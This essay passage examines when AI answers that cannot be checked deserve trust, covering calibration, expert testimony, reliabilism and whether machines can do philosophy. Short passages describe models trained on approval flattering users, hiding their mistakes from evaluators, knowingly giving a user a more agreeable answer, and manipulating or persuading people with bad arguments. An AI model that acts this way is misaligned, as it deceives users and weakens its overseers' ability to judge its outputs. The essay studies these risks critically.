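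A model can also check its own answer, with mixed results. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small open models judge whether answers they had just chosen were right. On hard science questions, this raised the same measure for one model from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions about common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.67, and for two other models, self-checking worked worse than using the probability of the answer.

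### When should a model decline to answer?

A confidence score is useful if it tells a model when to say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

which is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, 50% is enough, and if it is 100 times worse, the model needs to be more than 99% sure. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards sets L to 0, so a guess is never worse than admitting ignorance.

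Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models still typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Because these instructions had little effect, the researchers built the penalty into the training reward. On competition maths, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut the share of wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, though the model then declined about a third of the problems. A model trained this way on one set of medical questions made the same kind of trade-off on a set it had not seen.

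Following the rule well takes more than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They recommend that models express doubt instead of staying silent, so that "I'm not sure" means the model might well answer differently next time, though this would not help with a mistake the model makes every time.

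### Why confidence may not carry over

A model learns calibration by comparing its confidence with marked answers. In effect, it learns that its answers to questions with a certain degree of familiarity are right about 80% of the time. That rate comes from the questions it practised on and may not hold for others. Medical exam questions have one right answer and contain all the facts needed to find it. The surgery question may seem just as familiar, because the model has read thousands of pages about LASIK, but the answer depends on something the patient never mentioned.

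The rule for declining then fails without warning. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and declining scores 0. A model that is 90% confident of its advice answers, because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. But if advice of this kind is right only 60% of the time, the true expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should have declined.

Mohamadi's result on unseen medical questions is some evidence that caution transfers, but both sets of questions came from exams with answer keys. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers, and Meyer and colleagues warn that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields. Even the trivia test's answer key needed correcting. After Meyer and colleagues checked it by hand, the two models' measured accuracy rose by three to four points, because some confident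 answers marked wrong were correct.

A hospital could compare a model's confidence about surgical outcomes with what later happened to patients, and correct the confidence figures. The same check is possible only for short-range forecasts, and errors usually grow as forecasts extend further into the future. Checking whether claims about poverty in 2060 made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time would take many such claims and more than thirty years.

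## When is it reasonable to trust an adviser whose answers cannot be checked?

Every day, people act on answers they cannot check, and they are usually right to do so. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed some of his own unchecked beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. No one has time to look up the evidence for every such belief, and Hardwig doubted that he could ever follow the mathematics behind relativity.

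Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. The team looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted, and one group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If it were always unreasonable to believe what you haven't checked, even the people who produced this result could not reasonably believe it.

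Hardwig concluded that you can have good reasons to believe something if you have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. A patient who knows nothing about corneas can still know that a surgeon has spent years studying them. He also thought that a layperson should usually defer to a recognised expert rather than read up on the subject to reach an independent verdict. He allowed exceptions when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, as with the patient who has two opinions on LASIK, the layperson can only suspend belief or choose on some basis other than reason.

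Each chain of experts must also end with someone who has the evidence. A model's advice on LASIK may come from doctors who ran clinical trials, but the patient cannot easily tell whether it does or whether the model made up the figures. For a question about poverty in 2060, the chain ends with economists who have only studied other policies in other decades.

### Relying on a machine and trusting it

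Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier (1986) gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. A patient who trusts a surgeon relies on the surgeon's concern for her, and would feel betrayed if that concern turned out to be false.

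People rely on a thermometer without trusting it in Baier's sense. A chatbot is harder to classify because it gives advice in the words a caring person would use, but nobody has shown that it cares about the user or can owe her anything. The company that built it can make promises and break them. It therefore seems sensible to say that people rely on the model and trust, or distrust, the people responsible for it.

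Trust in a person can rest on reasons that don't apply to a machine, such as a surgeon's conscience or fear of losing a licence. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) starts from Hardwig's cases and argues that believing something on trust can itself justify the belief. Even if that is right about people, a user who merely relies on a chatbot needs some other reason to expect good answers.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

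Hardwig later called the layperson's trust at least partly blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that people who cannot judge an expert's reasons may still have reasons of their own for preferring one expert to another. He listed five places to look:

1. the arguments the experts give
2. whether other experts agree
3. appraisals by third parties, including formal qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
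5. their track records

A patient can't judge most of what a surgeon says about corneas, but she might notice that one surgeon answers every objection and another answers none. Goldman took this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He put less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. Answering objections is much weaker evidence of expertise in a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection whether or not a good one exists. Without feedback, the people Jones and colleagues tested could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

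**Agreement.** Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his word, and Goldman showed why with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If A and B both say that a claim is true, then

odds that it is true = odds before × P(A says so if true)/P(A says so if false) × P(B says so too if true)/P(B says so too if false)

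where the chances for B assume that A has already said so. Start from even odds and let A be right 80% of the time. A's word multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes the claim 80% likely. An equally good B who reached the same view separately multiplies them by 4 again, for 94%. A follower who always repeats A contributes 1/1, so the figure stays at 80%. It also stays there if B repeats A only 40% of the time, as long as B is equally likely to do so when A is wrong.

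Agreement among several chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, because the chatbots' developers trained them on much of the same text and such models often make the same mistakes. According to Goldman, a second adviser's opinion can add something if that adviser reached the view by a separate route or examined the first adviser's reasons for flaws. A model that calculates complication rates from a hospital's own records would add evidence to a chatbot's answer, while another chatbot trained on the same web pages would add little.

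**Appraisals.** A qualification shows that established experts were satisfied with someone. Goldman noted that it can mislead, citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise. A model's nearest equivalent is its score on exams and benchmarks. A surgeon's exam pass is also evidence of skills the exam didn't test, because surgeons who pass have usually had years of supervised practice. A model may pass the same exam without any of those skills. Examiners also cannot mark answers they cannot check, such as one about 2060, so exams don't test a model on those questions.

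Whether it is reasonable to trust an adviser depends partly on the adviser's interests. Goldman cited research on reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies chose to study more promising drugs, but a reader would be unwise to ignore it. A language model isn't paid for its answers, but its developer gains when people like them, and training on human approval can make the answers reflect that interest.

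A model can also pick up biases from its training text that serve other people's interests. Suppose it learns about a type of drug from 100 company-funded studies and 20 independent ones. At the rates above, about 13 of the 120 (11%) would be unfavourable, and a model that reproduces the balance of the literature will pass on that optimism. Goldman thought a bias shared by an entire field was the hardest kind for an outsider to detect.

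According to Goldman, an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Even someone who knows nothing about a subject can sometimes judge an expert's past answers, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say in 2000 whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right must know something that other people don't. Experts who prove themselves in this way can then train and vouch for others.

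Language models do unusually well by this standard. A developer can test a model on thousands of questions in an afternoon and publish the score, while few patients see their surgeon's complication rate. But the score covers only questions whose answers someone could check, and it applies only to the version tested, which the developer may soon replace.

### Subjects where only the competent can recognise competence

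A track record requires results that outsiders can eventually see. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen considers subjects that have none. He calls a subject subtle if only experts can tell good results from bad. Particle physics is probably subtle, but it isn't isolated, because nuclear engineers use it and anyone can see that their reactors work. A subject that is both subtle and isolated is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and possibly philosophy.

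The surgery question is not on an island, because patients can eventually tell whether they see well and whether their eyes hurt. The question about eating animals may well be on one. The poverty question is harder to place. Nguyen suspects that macroeconomics is subtle. He suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for fields such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests exist but are so obscure or slow that outsiders can hardly use them for a time.

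Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless in subjects where you need expertise to recognise an expert. Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need a moral expert can't recognise one, while those who can recognise one don't need one. Nguyen replies that hardly anybody is a complete moral novice. Suppose a friend keeps giving you arguments you hadn't thought of, and you accept them after thinking them over. You have judged each argument for yourself, and you still have reason to think that your friend understands the subject better than you do.

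But this method can make bad judgement worse. Sound judgement will lead you to good advisers, who will improve it, but if your judgement is badly flawed, you will choose advisers with the same flaws, who will confirm your mistakes and add to them. For example, a racist who sincerely looks for moral guidance will find other racists wise. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and says that it can trap careful, honest people as well as lazy ones.

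Chatbots could speed this up. A user who keeps the chatbot whose moral advice seems wisest to her is choosing an adviser using her own judgement, as everybody on an island must. If the developer also trained the chatbot on users' approval, its answers may move towards her opinions without her having to look for an adviser who shares them.

According to Nguyen, Sarah McGrath argues that morality has no independent check like the eye exam that shows whose sight is poor. One person may still find a good moral adviser, but two people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about who the moral experts are, so they can't settle their dispute by asking one. Cholbi has since argued that even the conditions for counting as a moral expert depend on which moral theory is true.

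McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) challenges moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, to explain why it seems fine to take a mechanic's word about an engine but odd to take someone's word that eating meat is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that we see other people as our equals in moral judgement, and deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. McGrath isn't a sceptic about moral knowledge in general. David Phillips's *Moral Knowledge* (2020), a review of her book of the same name, quotes her working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge.

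Other philosophers think some people can claim better moral judgement than their opponents. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* defends this for supporters of marriage equality and gender equality. We could also check whether people's lives go better after they follow an adviser. This could expose some bad advisers, but deciding that a life has gone better is partly a moral judgement, and we learn little from the check when the advice mainly affects animals such as hens.

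### What a good record on checkable questions shows

A developer could reply that a model with an excellent record on mathematics, law and medicine has earned some trust on everything else. A small calculation shows when this follows. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a system is one of two types:

| Type of system | Accuracy on checkable questions | Accuracy on hard-to-check questions |
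|---|---|---|
| Reliable everywhere | 90% | 90% |
| Reliable only where people can check | 90% | 50% |

Before any testing, we think the two types equally likely. The system then answers 900 of 1,000 checkable questions correctly. A system of either type had exactly the same chance of doing so, so the odds stay even, and they would stay even after a million questions. Our expected accuracy on the hard-to-check questions is

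0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

The good record is still useful evidence. Suppose we had also thought the system might be guessing on everything, with 50% accuracy, and had given each of the three possibilities a one-in-three chance. We would then have expected 63% accuracy on the hard-to-check questions. The record almost rules out guessing, which raises the figure to 70%. The record can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about questions it doesn't contain.

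To shift the odds, we need evidence that is more likely with one type of system than with the other. We can get it from questions that are hard to check when the system answers them but whose answers somebody learns later, as with eclipse predictions. Suppose we collect ten of these questions and assume that they are typical of the hard-to-check ones.

| Evidence | Odds that the system is reliable everywhere | Expected accuracy on hard-to-check questions |
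|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 checkable questions right | 1 to 1 | 70% |
| 7 of 10 later-settled questions right | 1 to 2 | 63% |
| 8 of 10 right | 4.4 to 1 | 83% |
| 9 of 10 right | 40 to 1 | 89% |

We learn more from ten relevant questions than from any number of irrelevant ones. If an adviser gets 9 out of 10 right, that result is about 40 times as likely from an adviser who is right 90% of the time as from one who guesses at random (0.9⁹ × 0.1 ÷ 0.5¹⁰). The questions must have been settled after the model's training data ends, or the answers may have been in that data. They must also resemble the questions we care about. That is hard for the poverty question, because the forecasts that people can already score cover a few years, not forty.

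Researchers could also look inside the system to see whether it answers both kinds of question in the same way. Suppose a test for this gave a positive result for 80% of the systems that are reliable everywhere and 20% of the others. A positive result would make the odds 4 to 1 that the system is reliable everywhere, and its expected accuracy 82%. But to learn those two percentages, researchers would have to try the test on systems whose answers to the harder questions they could check.

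The starting odds matter too, and the even odds used so far were only an assumption. Nguyen describes someone who knows that he has poor judgement about racial insensitivity and relies on a friend who is sensible about other moral matters. This is reasonable if good judgement in one part of morality usually comes with good judgement in the rest, as it often does in people. For language models, the best evidence about the starting odds comes from the experiments on transfer, which found more transfer between similar tasks than between distant ones.

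Whether 70% is good enough depends on the alternative. If the patient would choose correctly only 55% of the time on her own and has to decide today, she should follow the system. Hardwig similarly argued that a lesser expert's opinion is still better than a layperson's. If she can wait, the rule for when a model should decline to answer applies to her too, and 70% may be too low when a mistake would be serious.

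### Does the user need reasons that she can grasp?

Nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind a chatbot's answer, but on one view a person can still be justified in believing it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed this view, computational reliabilism, in 2018 for computer simulations, which scientists also cannot follow step by step. It applies Goldman's 1979 idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a simulation gives mostly true results, a scientist can be justified in believing one of them without knowing how the computer arrived at it. Durán extended the view to machine learning in 2025.

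Durán and Formanek gave four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

| Source of evidence | Weather forecast for tomorrow | Forecast of a policy's effect on poverty in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the program and comparing its results with the world | Yes, every day | The program, yes, but not the effect |
| Robustness: checking whether the result survives changes in the assumptions | Yes | Yes, although a shared mistake would survive too |
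| A history of successes and failures | Long | Only for shorter forecasts |
| Expert knowledge behind the model | Strong | Disputed |

The view explains well why we can believe a weather forecast. It is less useful for questions about poverty, because much of the evidence for reliability again consists of observed outcomes.

The opposing view is that a person needs reasons she can grasp herself. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued for this in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think that he is one. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced the belief, yet from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice on LASIK only because it sounded sure is in a similar position, even if the chatbot is excellent at such advice.

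Reliabilists can answer that people can be justified without knowing that they are. A small child, for example, knows many things she can't defend. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help the patient, who has to decide whether to follow the advice before she knows whether the process that produced it is reliable.

The demand for reasons need not be very strict, however. If the patient had to understand how the system reached its answer, then by the same standard she could not rely on surgeons, and the 99 researchers who wrote the paper together could not have relied on one another. Hardwig's standard requires only that she have good reasons to think the system gets this kind of question right, and independent testers could give her those without explaining its calculations. An explanation from the chatbot would be a weaker reason to trust it, since a long one can persuade her without being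 right.

Under both views, we then have to decide what counts as "this kind of question", a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of medical questions, 80% of questions about eye surgery, and 60% of questions that depend on what a patient would regret. Its advice on whether a patient would regret eye surgery belongs to all three groups. The narrowest group is the most relevant, but it is also likely to have the fewest checked answers. A hospital could check more of them by recording the advice and asking patients years later how they feel about their decision. For a policy's effect in 2060, the narrowest group has no checked answers, and anyone who quotes the system's accuracy on economics exams is using a wider group without saying so.

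## Could machines give trustworthy answers in philosophy and ethics?

Philosophy is a hard test for any method of getting trustworthy answers from a machine, because almost nothing outside the subject shows who is right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has access to a true answer or an accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. The question about eating animals fits that description well, as does whether people have free will.

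A computer can check some philosophical work, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether four attractive moral principles contradict one another. Philosophers then have to decide which principle to give up, and they usually disagree. Cooper and colleagues remark that philosophers have settled few of their big debates. If experts divide evenly among three incompatible theories, at least two-thirds of them are wrong, so a machine that reasoned like a typical expert would probably be wrong too.

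### Why philosophy could fall behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, thinks the arrival of powerful AI could go badly if machines are bad at philosophy. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators of the time drew convincing landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, because hands can take many poses and good pictures of them were scarce in the training data. These errors could be fixed, since anyone can photograph more hands, we understand their anatomy, and a viewer spots a sixth finger at once. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, but nobody can quickly produce more of them or state the principles that make them good, and it is hard to tell whether a model is getting better at philosophy. Image generators have since become much better at drawing hands, which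 fits his argument.

Dai worries that AI will speed up technology without speeding up the wisdom people need to handle it. He thinks a society could probably recover from bad economic advice, but perhaps not from some philosophical mistakes. For example, people might use AI to lock in their present values permanently to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. AI systems trained to persuade might also convince people with bad philosophical arguments that nobody knows how to resist. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that defending against such persuasion may require understanding how philosophy itself works, which he calls metaphilosophy. Judging by similar fields, he thinks this could take decades.

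Bad ethics in an AI system may be harder to notice than bad maths, because maths answers can be checked and a system with bad ethics could still write excellent prose. One reader of the essay on hands objected that people would not hand over power to a system they knew was bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it couldn't do maths. That is reassuring only about systems whose philosophy is obviously poor.

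Another objection is that philosophy may not be so different from the sciences. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that it is a science, though not a natural one, and that it advances as other sciences do, through small contributions from thousands of people. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if so, an AI able to automate the sciences could also automate philosophy. Dai replies that we have formal theories, though imperfect ones, of how science and mathematics work, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy. Anyone who considers philosophy a science would have to explain that gap. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly identifies the lack of a working definition of philosophy as the main obstacle to automating it.

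One reader gave a more practical reply to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), arguing that people reason badly over long abstract chains unless they get feedback from reality. The reader expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard alone. This may well be good advice about making decisions, but it is harder to see how building a company could help someone learn how much a hen's suffering counts.

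### The case for optimism

The fullest recent case on the other side is *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate has no time frame and does not apply to any particular method. He is more confident in a separate claim, that AIs will probably come closer to the right answers than people do, even if they miss them.

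The main argument starts from the premise that people already know things nobody can verify. We know that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that no leprechaun made soup in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. According to Bentham's Bulldog, philosophers also know some harder things, such as that average utilitarianism is false. Average utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Suppose 100 people live in agony, each with a welfare of −10. Adding another 100 people who suffer at −5 would raise the average to −7.5, so the theory implies that adding them is an improvement.

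The next premise is that the human ability to do philosophy is a by-product of general intelligence, which evolution favoured because it helped our ancestors have children, not because it helped them answer philosophical and ethical questions correctly. Developers can aim at philosophical competence more directly, so they should eventually produce systems that have more of it than humans do.

The first premise is the weak point because the examples differ. We reject the leprechaun by the same reasoning that serves us well in daily life, where we often find out whether we were right, but we reject average utilitarianism because adding misery strikes us as obviously bad. A sceptic can say that evolution would have given us strong feelings about suffering whether or not moral facts existed. The essay's author also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle on which experts still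 disagree. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and wipe her memory after each waking. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Over 1,000 tosses there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of her wakings follow heads. Everybody accepts this arithmetic, but some philosophers dispute that it answers the question and say the probability is still a half.

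Humans may have moral knowledge only because moral facts depend on human attitudes, in which case our success wouldn't show that an AI could succeed. Bentham's Bulldog answers that whether God exists doesn't depend on our attitudes, and that if moral facts did, an AI's job would be easier. A system that has never felt pain might also be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models absorb human intuitions from text, and that developers could build conscious AIs if consciousness turned out to be necessary. A model that absorbed our intuitions would agree with us about pain, but it would be imitating us, which would help only where our intuitions are sound.

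AI systems might also become competent at philosophy by default, if the general intelligence they need for science and strategy is enough. The essay treats this as an open question. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong. The essay also expresses the hope that a large workforce of advanced AIs would invent better methods than anyone has so far, but acknowledges that designing a good method might require already knowing the answers the method is meant to find.

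### A ladder of graders

One proposal in the essay is to build up competence in steps. Philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers adjust the AIs to earn better grades. The resulting AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. This depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, a reader can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is very good without being able to match him. The graders reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusion, unless the conclusion is so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed.

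Cooper and colleagues have gathered evidence relevant to the bottom rung. They collected 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, about half of them written by models. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the argument and whether its claims were correct, and gave it an overall score.

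One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it between 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if nobody ought to do anything. Another critique was that the moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a strong model in 2025, scored the first critique 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a verdict without much thought.

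They scored each model on every pair of critiques of the same argument. A model that puts a pair in the wrong order loses the difference between the expert's two scores. It loses about 1 for ranking the bad Aunt Dahlia critique above the good one, but only 0.05 for swapping two critiques that the expert scored 0.35 and 0.30. The average loss over all the pairs and arguments was 0.173 for random scoring, 0.146 for GPT-4o, and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model they tested. Newer and larger models usually did better.

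Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small enough to be chance. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, developers can't rely on training in maths and code to improve answers in philosophy and ethics, though the models tested are now more than a year old.

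The scores may overstate the models' ability. The team's own long critiques were nearly always strong and the model-written ones were more often weak, so a model could score well by recognising whether the team or a model had written each critique. The ranking also compares models with a single rater, Emery Cooper, who had reviewed her biggest disagreements with the strongest model judges. If she changed her mind as a result, the answer key may have moved closer to the models' judgments.

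Still, the experts' ratings give some support to the idea that people can grade arguments without agreeing on conclusions. Four of them rated a critique of the argument that people can simply vote honestly under approval voting, where voters tick every candidate they approve of. The critique was that someone who likes two candidates almost equally, and is sure that the third can't win, does better to tick only her favourite. The experts' ratings of the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. This is one example that the team chose to print, so it cannot show how often raters agree.

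Higher up the ladder, no expert is available to compare the grades with. If the first philosophers slightly overrate elegant arguments, the AIs they train will learn to be elegant, and may reward elegance even more when they grade the next generation. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for people's approval made its mistakes harder for people to catch, and each rung repeats that kind of training. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein on Forethought's podcast, also doubts that AIs grading AIs would work as well as the plan needs.

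According to the essay, the ability to recognise better work might run out at some level, and the ideal follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. Rewarding only skill at each level could then lead to either. The suggested safeguard is to train several lines of AIs and trust them where they converge. As with any group of advisers, agreement would mean more if the lines had learned from different sources, such as different philosophical traditions.

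### A contest between ways of reasoning

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan for getting philosophical answers from AI without anyone having to grade philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would build several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules about how to reason. The constitutions might differ in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and in whether they favor simple theories or a close fit to the data. The AIs would compete on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people would then put the philosophical questions to the winner.

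This improves on asking whichever model is best at maths, because the contest compares ways of reasoning, and a good way of reasoning may be useful in more than one subject. It could also remove some common errors, such as people's tendency to neglect the size of a problem because they cannot picture it. A system without that fault would be better placed to answer a question that involves billions of hens.

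But a contest can only test rules that affect the score. Suppose each constitution has four rules, and each rule has two possible settings, which makes 16 possible constitutions. Two of the rules affect proofs and forecasts. The other two matter only in ethics, and one of them sets how much weight to give the feeling that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Even a perfect contest would leave four constitutions tied for first place, and those four could disagree about eating animals. Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of the best constitutions, which would guard against the quirks of any one of them but not against a wrong intuition that all four started from.

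A rule could also win for reasons that don't apply to ethics. Preferring simple theories has worked well in physics, but in ethics it would favour a theory with a single principle, such as maximising pleasure, over one with many separate duties. Philosophers disagree about whether morality is that simple, and success in physics is weak evidence either way. The essay accepts that having the right starting intuitions may matter more in morality than reasoning well, but still considers this plan arguably the most promising, because it is hard to see what else could give us more assurance.

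### Answers that people would endorse

Both plans work best if there is a right answer to find. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), doubts that there always is. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, though the essay gives only his own views. He sees much of philosophy as extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. We learn the word "cruel" from cases like kicking a dog, and then have to decide whether it applies to keeping a hen in a small cage. Philosophers move back and forth between their intuitions about cases and their general principles, revising both until they fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

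Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will answer differently, and even people who share values could extend them in different ways, with nothing to make one way correct. They may still care a great deal which way is chosen, because one way is their own. He therefore hopes for AIs that reason in ways people would endorse on reflection, and he calls this "human-like" philosophy to leave open whether it is also correct.

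He separates an AI's capability to reason like this from its disposition to do so. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, since a superintelligent system would know how people extend their concepts. The harder part is getting the system to use that knowledge. For example, a chatbot might predict that a user who heard all the arguments would come to think it wrong to buy eggs from caged hens. If its developer had trained it on users' approval, it might still tell her that buying them is fine.

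Aiming at what people would endorse avoids the argument about moral facts, but the answers remain hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we can verify what people would care about under other conditions. That seems true only for conditions close to their present ones. Researchers can give people more time and more arguments and see whether they change their minds, much as Evans and colleagues recorded people's judgements after a few minutes of extra thought. But nobody can observe what a person would conclude after reflecting for 200 years.

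The conclusion may also depend on who guides the reflection. Carlsmith is especially concerned about manipulation, because very capable AIs will be able to predict how a person will respond to almost anything they say. Suppose an AI wants to know whether a certain way of persuading a user counts as manipulating her. She will say yes or no depending on how the AI describes the situation, so it can't settle the question by asking her. Carlsmith thinks AIs will have to handle this problem well even while they are helping us with other problems.

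He is less worried than Dai about most other philosophical questions, because people get many of them wrong all the time and still manage. An AI can avoid obvious lies without having exactly our concept of honesty, and when it is unsure, it can often ask. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the subtler problems.

Carlsmith grants that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick feedback, because no outcome ever shows whether an ethical answer was right. He proposes collecting examples of good philosophical reasoning from people facing real decisions rather than from academic papers. He also suggests letting AIs reflect on their own values in a contained setting to see what they conclude.

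In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argued that human philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong, and that an AI that reasoned as they do would inherit those errors. Developers would also have to choose between imposing their own philosophical tradition and somehow reproducing all traditions, and he finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different things even after reflection, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whose instructions it should obey. This means that two users could each get an answer about eating meat that they would endorse, even though the two answers contradict each other.

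Dai also fears that AIs will overtake people in most fields while they are still bad at philosophy, and that by then it would be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way this could be avoided: the AIs might recognise this weakness, understand the danger, and favour a pause themselves. However, he expects them to lack that kind of judgement too.

### How people rate machine philosophy

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models, reports that GPT-3 could produce texts comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and that these texts were most convincing to nonspecialists. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues published the Dennett study in 2023, and present models write far better than GPT-3. But a text can sound like Dennett without being right. Dennett's critics think he was badly mistaken about consciousness, and a perfect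 imitation would repeat whatever mistakes he made.

Models' moral advice also gets high ratings. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) mentions studies in which people rated models' moral answers as more thoughtful or more trustworthy than answers written by people, and Dillion and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025. These ratings measure approval, and a reader can approve of advice because it is polite, well organised or close to what she already thought. For example, a group made up mostly of meat eaters might well prefer an answer that excuses eating meat.

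Advice can also shape the opinion that people then use to judge it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. A person who adopts a moral view without hearing a reason for it has not done anything like the reflection Carlsmith has in mind, and if she then rates the advice as sound, the advice has partly shaped her rating.

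It may be better to have experts mark the reasoning. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* criticises tests that check only whether a model picks the expected verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) is a test that puts more weight on a model's reasoning than on its verdict, built with the help of 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates. In some of its dilemmas the model is an adviser, and in others it has to act. A separate set of 150 scenarios covers five moral theories, with 30 for each.

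Experts who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat eggs could still agree on much of what a good answer should contain, such as what scientists know about hens' capacity to suffer, how much worse off the user would be without eggs, and what each moral theory implies about her case. They could grade a chatbot's answer on these points. A user who knew that chatbots scored well on them could reasonably rely on one to show her considerations she had missed. She would have much less reason to rely on its opinion of how much hens' suffering should weigh against her own interest in eating eggs.

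## Could machines be trusted to judge whether an AI system is safe?

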